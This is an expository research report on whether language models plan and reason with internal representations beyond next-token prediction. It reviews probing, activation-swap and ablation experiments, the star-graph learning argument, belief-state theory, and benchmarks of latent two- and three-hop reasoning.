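# Whether Planning and Multi-Step Reasoning in Language Models Rely on Internal Representations Distinct from Next-Token Prediction

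## Next-token prediction, hidden states and the question at issue

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train the network on large collections of text, adjusting its weights (the stored numbers that determine what it computes) so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. The trained network writes by predicting one token at a time, yet it can translate, do arithmetic and complete a rhyming couplet. Some tasks seem to need more than a good guess at the next word. The rhyme at the end of a line constrains the words before it, and answering a question can require a fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. It is not obvious whether the network handles such cases with the same processing it uses for any fluent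 sentence, or with internal representations that fluent sentences don't need.

### From tokens to a probability

Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, gives "8" as its likeliest continuation. The prompt has eleven words, and for simplicity each can count as one token. The network first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which the network keeps at every token position and which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard update for one layer, here in slightly simplified notation:

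h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the layer's attention part adds, and f(ℓ) is what its feed-forward part adds. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Before the first layer, the vector at the final "is" encodes little beyond the word itself, and the words "legs", "spins" and "webs" can affect it only through attention. Researchers call the value of the residual stream at a given layer and position an activation, or hidden state.

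After the last layer, L, the network converts the activation at the final position into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h(L)))

The function "norm" rescales the vector. The unembedding matrix, W_U, has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by the rescaled vector produces one score per token. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. If "8" scores two points more than "6", it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. A single run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

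Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that choosing a token is a further step. A decoding policy either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software then appends that token to the text and runs the network again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) introduces these models using the chain rule of probability, which states that the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

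Only the activation at the last layer has to work as a prediction. The equations do not determine what the vectors in the middle layers represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) examines those layers with a method that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. On the prompt about webs, the method found "spider". This word is an intermediate, meaning a concept that the model has to work out on the way to its answer and that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The paper describes the words its method finds as "neither pure echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token".

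### Three meanings of one phrase

Whether "spider" is part of next-token prediction depends on which of three things that phrase refers to. Much of the argument over whether language models are "just next-token predictors" comes from people switching between these meanings.

"Next-token prediction" can mean the training objective. At each position in the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss. Every representation in the trained network, including "spider", is a result of this process, so none can be distinct from next-token prediction in origin.

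Later training complicates this a little. Developers tune most models on example conversations and human preferences, and Lin points out that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that a model optimised for answering questions has acquired a new function, much as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker started refining it as one. They may well be right about what the system is for, but that does not help much here. The Anthropic researchers found representations of unspoken words already active in a model that had only been through next-token training, so the later stages are not needed to explain why such representations exist.

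Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The analogy shows that we can't infer what a system computes from how it arose, but it leaves open what a given network does compute. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds technical support by showing how the next-token objective itself can produce features that are of no use for predicting the immediate next token, partly because later positions can draw on them through attention.

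"Next-token prediction" can also mean the output operation, the step from the last activation to a distribution over tokens. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as an opponent, calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what a language model does. In this sense he is correct. But every forward pass ends this way, so the description does not explain how processing a nursery rhyme differs from processing a proof. A representation can easily be distinct from the output operation. For example, "spider" is present in the middle layers before the model outputs "8", which is a different concept.

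The last meaning is a strategy in which the model supposedly picks each word from surface statistics, meaning counts of which strings tend to follow which. Unlike the other two, this is a claim about mechanism, and it could be false. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) gives perhaps the most concrete picture of what this strategy would involve. Each of Nguyen's rules makes a pattern from a few recent tokens by keeping some, ignoring others and treating others as wildcards, then counts what followed that pattern in the training data. After "the tired dog", one rule counts continuations of exactly those words, and another counts continuations of "the", any word at all, and "dog". For each context, Nguyen looked for the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's. That rule's top choice matched the model's for 79% of predictions on a collection of simple children's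 stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

Those figures are high for such crude rules, and they suggest that much fluent text could be predicted from local statistics. The models were small, though, with 160 million parameters in the main experiments on the stories. Nguyen also calls the result a description, not an explanation, because he selects the best rule for each case after seeing what the model predicted. The method doesn't explain why different rules fit different cases.

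In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue against the stronger view, that a system which learns from strings can represent only strings. They call this view the String Statistics Strawman. They note that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only sound patterns. In their view, whether a particular network represents more than strings is an empirical question.

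A correct answer does not show whether a model reasoned through an intermediate step. Asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a model could in principle reach "8" without representing "spider", because "webs", "legs" and "8" appear together in many texts. Any single correct answer could therefore come from these word associations, and evidence against that explanation has to come from something other than the answer.

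### What the experiments have to compare

Showing that a model has rich hidden states would not be enough either, since routine text needs them too. Astral Codex Ten describes how Claude ends a line at the right width by tracking how many characters the line already holds, using curved structures in a six-dimensional space. This is very different from counting strings, yet it serves a routine kind of next-token prediction. A contrast between tasks with and without internal representations would therefore fail.

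The testable question is whether planning, multi-step reasoning and flexible generalisation depend more on some identifiable internal content than fluent writing does. Content is identifiable here if experimenters can specify it without first looking at which tasks fail when it is removed. If removing it impaired fluent writing just as badly, or impaired nothing, the answer would be no.

Planning is the hardest of the three abilities to define. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines it as organising intermediate computations to support coherent long-range text, which is broad enough to cover much ordinary writing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a narrower test with two conditions. The model must represent a later word or concept, and that representation must cause it to produce that word or concept (forward planning). The same representation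 must also cause the model to produce earlier words that fit the later one (backward planning). Their simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" meets both conditions.

The second condition, that the representation must also affect the words in between, rules out cases that could otherwise pass for planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of "The capital of Texas", which continues with "is" and then "Austin". A model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and that representation may later produce the word. But "is" would follow whatever the capital was, so the model has not planned around Austin. They also imagine a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could easily read its future tokens off its activations, but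 it would not be planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also require an effect on the words in between. This stricter usage suits this report better, because the looser one would by definition make planning hard to tell apart from fluency.

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through at least one intermediate result. The spider prompt takes two steps, from webs to the animal and from the animal to its number of legs. Arithmetic can take more. To evaluate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model can compute 21 and then 42 before it reaches 49. A model can write such steps out before answering, which is called a chain of thought, or carry them out only in its activations, which is called latent reasoning. Latent reasoning raises most directly the question of whether models rely on internal representations distinct from next-token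 prediction.

Flexible generalisation is the use of one piece of information in whatever operation the context calls for. Given France, a model can supply the capital, the main language or the continent. It could answer all three questions well using one shared representation of France or a separate copy for each kind of question, so good answers alone do not show which it uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a test in which one internal representation of France is changed to China. All the answers should change together if the operations draw on a common representation, but at most one should change if there are separate copies.

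### Three grades of evidence

The weakest useful result is that researchers can read the information from the activations. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some property, such as the coming rhyme, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Anthropic compares information that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

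*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives the clearest warning that a model may not use information that probes can recover from its activations. Ma and Rui gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes on the activation at the line break, before the second line began. In the largest models of three families, the probes recovered the word that would end the second line much more accurately from the line break than from positions just after it. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from overall word frequencies. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme took over in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although the probes had found the rhyme there too. Those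 models kept drawing on the rhyme word at the end of the first line.

The next grade of evidence comes from changing the information and observing the output. Ma and Rui exchanged a whole activation. A swap is more selective because it exchanges one concept's representation for another's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6". This is much better evidence than a probe, because it shows that the later step takes its input from the representation. However, a swap that redirects a reasoning task doesn't show whether fluent text depends on the same content, which would require running the swap on fluent text as well.

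The third grade is a dissociation, in which one intervention harms some tasks and spares others. Most of the relevant experiments use ablation, which removes a component or a set of directions from the model's activations. In a small-scale example, Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features for planned words such as "accountant" in cases where the model had chosen the right article. Performance fell where the right article was "an" and hardly changed where it was "a". They interpret this to mean that the model defaults to "a", the more common article, so the plan matters only when the model has to go against that default. On a much larger scale, the Anthropic researchers suppressed the most active part of what they call the J-space, a set of activation patterns built from directions that each correspond to a word the model is disposed to say, now or later. Two-step reasoning collapsed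 under the strongest suppression, while most predictions on ordinary text suffered far less.

A result of that kind bears directly on the question, but it can mislead in two ways. First, difficult tasks may be the first to fail under any damage, so the comparison needs a control, such as removing random directions. Second, the result can be circular. The Anthropic researchers call a task automatic if it does not depend on the J-space, and they suggest that this independence could serve as the definition of the word. Under that definition, a model can still do automatic tasks without the J-space by construction. The informative part is which tasks it can still do, especially if the experimenters predicted them beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet make that prediction for an arbitrary task.

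## Theory: what training on the next token requires of internal state

Suppression experiments test what a trained model relies on. Theory can address why training that scores one token at a time would lead a network to represent later text at all, and whether such training requires it to.

### How a later loss reaches an earlier activation

Each training step computes a gradient, which measures for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The step then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss for a passage is the total of the losses at all its positions.

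In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the loss at "is" depends on the probability of "an", and the loss at "an" depends on the probability of "accountant". While processing "an", the network uses attention to read activations it has already computed at earlier words, including "records". A small change to the activation at "records" can therefore change the probability of "accountant", three words later. The gradient follows this path in reverse, from the loss at "an" back through attention to the activation at "records", and then to the weights that produced it.

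Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make the bookkeeping explicit by treating the network as if it had a separate copy of its weights, θ_i, at each position i. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j, the gradient is a double sum:

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j

A passage with three positions gives six terms. The three with i = j improve the prediction at the position where the weights act. The three with i < j adjust the processing at one position to lower the loss at a later one. A real network uses the same weights at every position, so each update adds all six terms together. Training can therefore strengthen a feature that doesn't help predict the next token, if it lowers the loss on a later token. This is one way the seemingly useless features that Rofin and colleagues studied can arise.

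The derivation shows that this pressure exists but not how strong it is. In the open model Pythia-410M, Wu and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that improves the current prediction was consistently larger than the part that improves later ones.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

An activation could contain information about later text for two reasons. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the network computes features because they will help later, even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction and use capacity that could have improved it. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that are best for the current prediction happen to be the ones later positions need.

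To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by deleting the terms with i < j from the gradient. Later positions in a myopic model can still read earlier activations, but the network is not trained to make those activations useful to later positions. Any benefit from earlier activations must therefore come from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

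They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n the network receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

y_n = z_n · [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) · x_n

With the switch off, the answer is x_n. With the switch on, it is a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. The value sin(10x_n) is never needed at position n, but a two-layer network can compute and store one sine per position much more easily than it can compute ten at once. When p is 0.01, about 90% of these stored values are never useful, because the switch stays off for the next ten positions. Ordinary training produced the stored sines anyway. The resulting model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe also recovered sin(10x_n) from the first layer's output.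 The probe could not have computed the sine itself, since x_n and sin(10x_n) have almost no linear correlation.

The result was very different on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 and myopic training 3.40, while a version that could not read earlier positions reached only 5.33. Breadcrumbs alone therefore gave the myopic model about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model got from context. The remaining gap of 0.12 means the ordinary model put roughly 13% more probability on the correct token. The ordinary model also seemed to lose little accuracy on the current token by computing features for later ones. When the researchers gave a new model the ordinary model's past activations and trained it only to predict the current token, its loss was just 0.02 lower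 than the ordinary model's.

The gap widened with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest size tested. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models do more pre-caching. The result is suggestive, but these runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so they don't show what a large model would learn if its training were myopic from the beginning. The sequences were again only 64 tokens long, so the runs couldn't show any benefit from preparing over longer distances.

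A multiplication test showed pre-caching more directly. It used numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the network more forward passes before it answers. With the longer padding, the ordinary model did better, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, perhaps partly because the relevant digits are harder for attention to find in longer inputs.

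The myopia gap captures only features whose benefit comes entirely at later tokens, so a small gap is not evidence against planning or latent reasoning as such. On the prompt about webs, representing "spider" helps the model predict "8" in the same forward pass, so the loss on the current token rewards it. The current loss also rewards a representation of "accountant" if it helps the model choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires the planned word to influence the words leading up to it in this way, so a plan that meets the definition can arise without pre-caching.

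### The star-graph argument

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can fail to teach a network to look ahead even when the task requires it, so training may not produce an accurate next-token predictor. They distinguish this from the more familiar criticism that small errors accumulate as a model writes, which assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well. Under that criticism, a model with a 1% chance of error per token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in a 200-token answer.

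Their task uses a star-shaped graph, with several separate paths leading out from a central start node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then names the start and a goal at the end of one path. The model has to write the path that connects them. Suppose the edges are 1→3, 2→7, 5→4, 7→9, 5→2 and 4→1, the start is 5 and the goal is 9. The answer is 5, 2, 7, 9. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only one edge leads into 9, only one leads into 7, and so on. Working forwards, the model has to choose between 2 and 4 before it has written anything that would indicate which is right.

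The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the standard practice of giving the network the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict each next one. Once the input contains "5, 2", the network can find 7 by looking up the only edge that starts at 2, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. After the network has learned the cheat, it can learn the backward method only from the first choice. That choice requires a whole chain of lookups, and a single wrong link makes the answer no better than a guess, so a partly correct method does not reduce the loss. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, if there are C candidate operations for each of l steps, the time needed to find the right combination grows at least as fast as C^l.

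The gradient terms with i < j don't solve this problem, although in principle they could reward the network for working out the entire path at the start node. As the losses on the later nodes approach zero, so do their gradients, which leaves nothing for early preparation to improve. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) similarly describes the crucial early decision as getting too little gradient signal.

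Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent architecture Mamba. With up to 200,000 training graphs, the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as guessing would, or once in d attempts, where d is the number of paths. When given a first step chosen at random from the start node's neighbours, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, which is good evidence that they had learned the cheat. The exception was graphs with many paths, where training itself was difficult.

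Training on the reversed answer, from goal to start, greatly improved performance and allowed even models trained from scratch to solve the task. The architecture could therefore learn the necessary lookups. With "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier tokens in the input with uninformative placeholders, the models usually could not fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, however, they also solved new cases, learning the later nodes before the earlier ones.

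It is much less clear how far the result extends. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a proposed counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is sufficient to learn anything, accompanied by a conjecture about more complex planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novelist who must settle the backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book. They suspect that a next-token learner would invent arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution, but they acknowledge that this is hard to test.

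One reply is that the answer format matters a great deal. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that other theoretical work finds some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks to be learnable when the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer. Their star-graph data omit those steps. Another reply is that in the sine task, where the network outputs numbers instead of predicting tokens, the loss also has a separate term for each position, yet ordinary training taught the network to compute values in advance for later positions. The difference seems to be how much a later position can compute on its own. On a star graph, each later node takes one lookup, so computing it in advance saves nothing. In the sine task, a later position cannot easily compute all ten values at once.

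Natural text presumably contains both kinds of case. Ma and Rui's couplets may be an example, because the models that kept drawing on the first line's rhyme word had less need to store a plan at the line break. Later evidence also suggests that the training objective matters less than the star graph alone would imply. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, whose tasks include path-finding, found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that training on several future tokens at once only modestly reduced short-sighted behaviour.

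### Beliefs about the source

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, model text as coming from a source that moves between hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. An ideal predictor has access only to the tokens, so the best it can do is maintain a probability distribution over the hidden states, called a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, as any summary of the tokens so far that predicts the entire future as well as the full history does.

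Shai and colleagues' simplest source repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit. It has three hidden states, one for each kind of token that could be due. A predictor that starts without knowing its place in the cycle gives each state a probability of one third. After seeing a token x, it updates its belief η, a row of probabilities, by the rule

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

The matrix T(x) holds the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the total probability of x, so the new probabilities add up to one.

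Suppose the predictor sees "01". The 0 cannot have been the random bit, because a fixed 0 would have followed it, so the random bit must come next. If the predictor sees "10" instead, there are two equally likely explanations. Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, so a fixed 0 comes next, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, so a fixed 1 comes next.

| Tokens so far | Belief about what is due | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after that |
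|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random bit | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | A fixed 0 or a fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1 |

After either history, 0 and 1 are equally likely as the next token. But if that token is 0, the one after it is certain, and it differs between the two histories. A predictor that kept only the next-token probabilities could not determine which token follows the 0. Minimising the loss over the whole sequence therefore requires keeping information that does not help predict the next token.

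This argument is rigorous for a recurrent network, which carries one state forward from token to token. But a transformer can attend to the original tokens and compute the difference when it needs it. Shai and colleagues accept that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious", which is why their experiments matter.

They trained small transformers on sources whose hidden states they knew, then used linear regression to look for the correct beliefs about those states in the activations. One source emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs in the transformer's activations closely matched those between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched those between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The regression recovered the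 full arrangement of beliefs only from all the layers together. This fits the theory, because the network can discard a distinction before the output if it doesn't affect the next token.

These results support the idea that next-token training produces representations of more than the next token, but the sources were very small, with three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. Natural language would have more states than the residual stream has dimensions, so any such representation would have to be compressed. Like other probes, regression can't show that a network uses the information it recovers, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used these representations to update their beliefs. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the two-random-bits task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require the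 linear form, though training tends to produce it.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to a broader class of sources and examines whether networks represent the parts of a source separately. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* also builds on the theory, and proposes training a transformer to predict its own next hidden state so that it learns belief states. This training would have little purpose if the ordinary next-token loss already guaranteed that the model learns belief states.

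### What a base model already contains

A base model has been through next-token training but none of the later stages that turn it into an assistant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-space, the set of activation patterns built from word-linked directions, is already "present and load-bearing" in a base model.

The Anthropic researchers told a base model and the finished version to copy a sentence about a painting without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly. At the copied words, the researchers' method for reading the J-space found "Golden" in the base model and "bridge" in the finished one. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden concept appeared among the top five words in nearly every trial for both models. Representing the bridge does not help predict the next word of the sentence about the painting, so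 next-token training alone had produced a model that represents content its immediate output does not need.

Later training changed what the J-space contained. When a user reported taking a dangerous 8,000 mg of Tylenol, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the finished model's J-space while it was still reading the message. The base model's J-space contained "pain", "now" and "feels", as it did for a normal dose. The researchers conclude that later training adds the assistant's point of view to a structure that already exists.

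The evidence for the "load-bearing" claim is weaker, because the comparison the researchers cite consists of readings from the two models, which cannot show that either model uses what was read. They mainly studied finished models and do not know when the J-space emerges during next-token training or how it changes with model size.

Next-token training could plausibly produce a J-space. The reading method measures how changing an activation affects the model's outputs at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts, and gradients from later losses flow back along these same paths. Training a myopic model and looking for a J-space in it would help show whether later losses create the structure.

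The J-space is already present in the base model, so it cannot be a separate faculty that later training adds to a next-token predictor. Nor is a representation distinct from next-token prediction just because it carries information about more than the next token, since the belief-state argument shows that even routine prediction can require such information. If reasoning and planning do rely on distinct representations, the difference has to be in how the model uses them, with these tasks depending on J-space content that fluent writing can do without. Theory does not settle whether they do, because it can specify which histories a good predictor must tell apart, but not whether the network keeps that information in the same form for fluent text as for reasoning.

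## Behavioural tests: reasoning with and without written steps

Theory does not settle whether a trained network works through the steps of a problem in its activations. The most direct test is to ask the model a two-step question and have it answer without a chain of thought. If it answers correctly, and nothing else explains how, it must have done the first step in its activations. The main difficulty is ruling out other explanations.

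### Why a transformer benefits from writing things down

Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. Layer 20's output at one token can influence layers 21 and above, at that token and at later ones, but never layer 10. But the software feeds each written token back in as input, so a result that took every layer to compute becomes available to the first layer of the next forward pass. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a form of working memory, and argues that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

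Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it takes two lookups, or hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Suppose the network stores the first fact in its 20th layer and the second only in its 10th. If it has to answer immediately, it identifies Lennon only after passing the layer that links him to Ono. If it writes "John Lennon" first, it can process the name from the bottom layer up, so the second lookup can succeed.

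Making the model answer immediately therefore limits how many steps can build on one another. The total amount of computation can still vary, because the network processes every token of the prompt, and a longer prompt gives it more positions to work at. Wu and colleagues relied on this when they padded their multiplication problems. Theorists have also proved that transformers cannot solve certain problems without written steps, although Balesni and colleagues note that it is unclear how much these limits matter in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

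### Right answers without reasoning

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested models on queries such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning is that she was born in 1984 and the United States hosted that year's Games. But a model could also answer correctly because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, or by guessing a common answer. They therefore excluded queries where the person and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

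A model can also memorise the answer to the whole question, since someone has probably written that Yoko Ono married the singer of "Imagine". Balesni and colleagues interpret earlier work as showing that memorisation explains much, but not all, of models' success on real-world facts without written steps. It is hard to search the training text thoroughly enough to be sure whether it contains the answer. Even if no document states the answer, two facts that regularly appear together may lead the network to connect the first item directly to the last, skipping the intermediate one.

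One way round all this is to teach the model facts that nobody has ever written about.

### Planting invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 pairs of facts about fictional people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. They then fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) by training them further on these facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the training data contained only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings, and the models were tested on the two-hop questions.

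The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the test questions when they could write the intermediate name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Because a model can improve without getting more answers right, Balesni and colleagues also measured the two open models' loss on the correct answers. It was about the same as the loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions, which means the models gave the right city hardly any more probability than a city from another question.

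Two changes to Llama's training did not improve its accuracy. In the first, the researchers trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers and the second into the layers above, so that the lookups could happen in the right order. Bad ordering was probably not the whole explanation, because if facts landed in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50%. The second change added a loss term that rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person partway through the network. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

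Llama could, however, answer some questions without written steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if the prompt listed them along with ten unrelated pairs. Balesni and colleagues count both cases as latent reasoning, but the first is weak evidence. As they suggest, a model trained on a document containing both facts can learn that "Russ" predicts "Showing", which is the kind of direct association the invented facts were meant to exclude. In the second case, the model doesn't have to recall anything, because it can use attention to retrieve both facts from the prompt.

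Much better evidence comes from pairing an invented fact with a real one. For example, Llama learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then had to give that language's creator or release year. No text connects her with Martin Odersky, who created Scala, so Llama could not have memorised the answer or reached it by association. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written steps, clearly above chance. It could recall the real-world facts only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in very roughly three out of ten cases where it could recall both.

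The same model's failure when both facts are invented is harder to explain. Balesni and colleagues speculate that learning "Russ is married to Hay" produces a representation of Hay suited to outputting the name, whereas looking up Hay's birthplace needs one suited to use as an input. Writing the name down would convert the first into the second. If this is right, an intermediate must be present in the activations and also be in a form that later layers can use. But the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain why one real fact is enough to restore the ability, and the researchers leave that to future work.

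Fine-tuning may be an unusual way to acquire facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models after general-purpose pretraining, using prompts that end with a person's name and "was born in the year of". In the two-hop version, the answer depends on an intermediate person whom the prompt does not ask the model to name. Every model scored at least 99% when one hop was enough. With two hops, most stayed near random guessing, and only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage. Two-hop reasoning without written steps therefore seems to emerge late in training on ordinary text, long after single lookups have become easy.

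### Answering through the choice of language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, used a different method to stop models from writing out their reasoning: they made the first token of the response carry the answer. A typical item, written in English, tells the model to respond in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is less, then gives it an unrelated task. The model has to make the comparison before it writes anything, and the correct choice is never English, the language it would normally use. There are 250 items for each of eight kinds of reasoning, including arithmetic, cause and effect, spatial layout and other people's beliefs. Each item appears in two orders, for a total of 4,000.

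GPT-4.5 did best of the 18 models, with about 75% correct, followed by Grok-2 with 67% and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 66%. Small models generally did badly, and Llama 4 Scout got only 11.5%. Larger models were not always much better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did almost as well as the 405-billion-parameter version.

A model might score well on the main test by switching languages whenever a puzzle mentions another language. To check this, Hagendorff and Fabi ran 800 items in which English was the correct choice, and the models averaged 86.5%. They conclude that shortcuts are unlikely to be a major factor. Indiscriminate switching does seem unlikely, but English is also the default, so a model that ignored the puzzles and always responded in English would get a perfect score on the control and zero on the main test. A model therefore has to do well on both to show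 that it is solving the puzzles.

Hagendorff and Fabi's test of harder arithmetic has a similar weakness. They told models to respond in English if two numbers added up to a stated total, and otherwise in another language, and they made the numbers larger as the test went on. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and declined only slightly, while the accuracy of some other models fell sharply. But GPT-4o mini, which got only 39.9% on the main benchmark, averaged 85.8% here and also declined little. Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that it used a shortcut, and the design allowed an easy one because the stated total was always wrong. A model could get every item right by always following the "otherwise" instruction, without adding anything.

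The benchmark is reasonable evidence that the best of these models can evaluate a condition and act on it before writing the first token. It is weaker evidence of how many dependent steps they can take, since many items depend on a single judgement, such as whether sound travels faster in solids than in gases.

### Longer chains and newer models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested longer chains using facts that models already know. A two-hop example asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). A three-hop example asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Pushkin's age at death (37, so Nebraska, whose flower is goldenrod).

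Greenblatt took several precautions against shortcuts. The facts in each chain have little to do with each other, so few texts are likely to connect them. Every type of question has many possible answers, so guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time. The dataset also avoids phrases like "17th US president", because models may treat that as little more than another name for Andrew Johnson, which would remove a hop.

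| Model | Two hops correct | Three hops correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Google provides no way to turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's scores.

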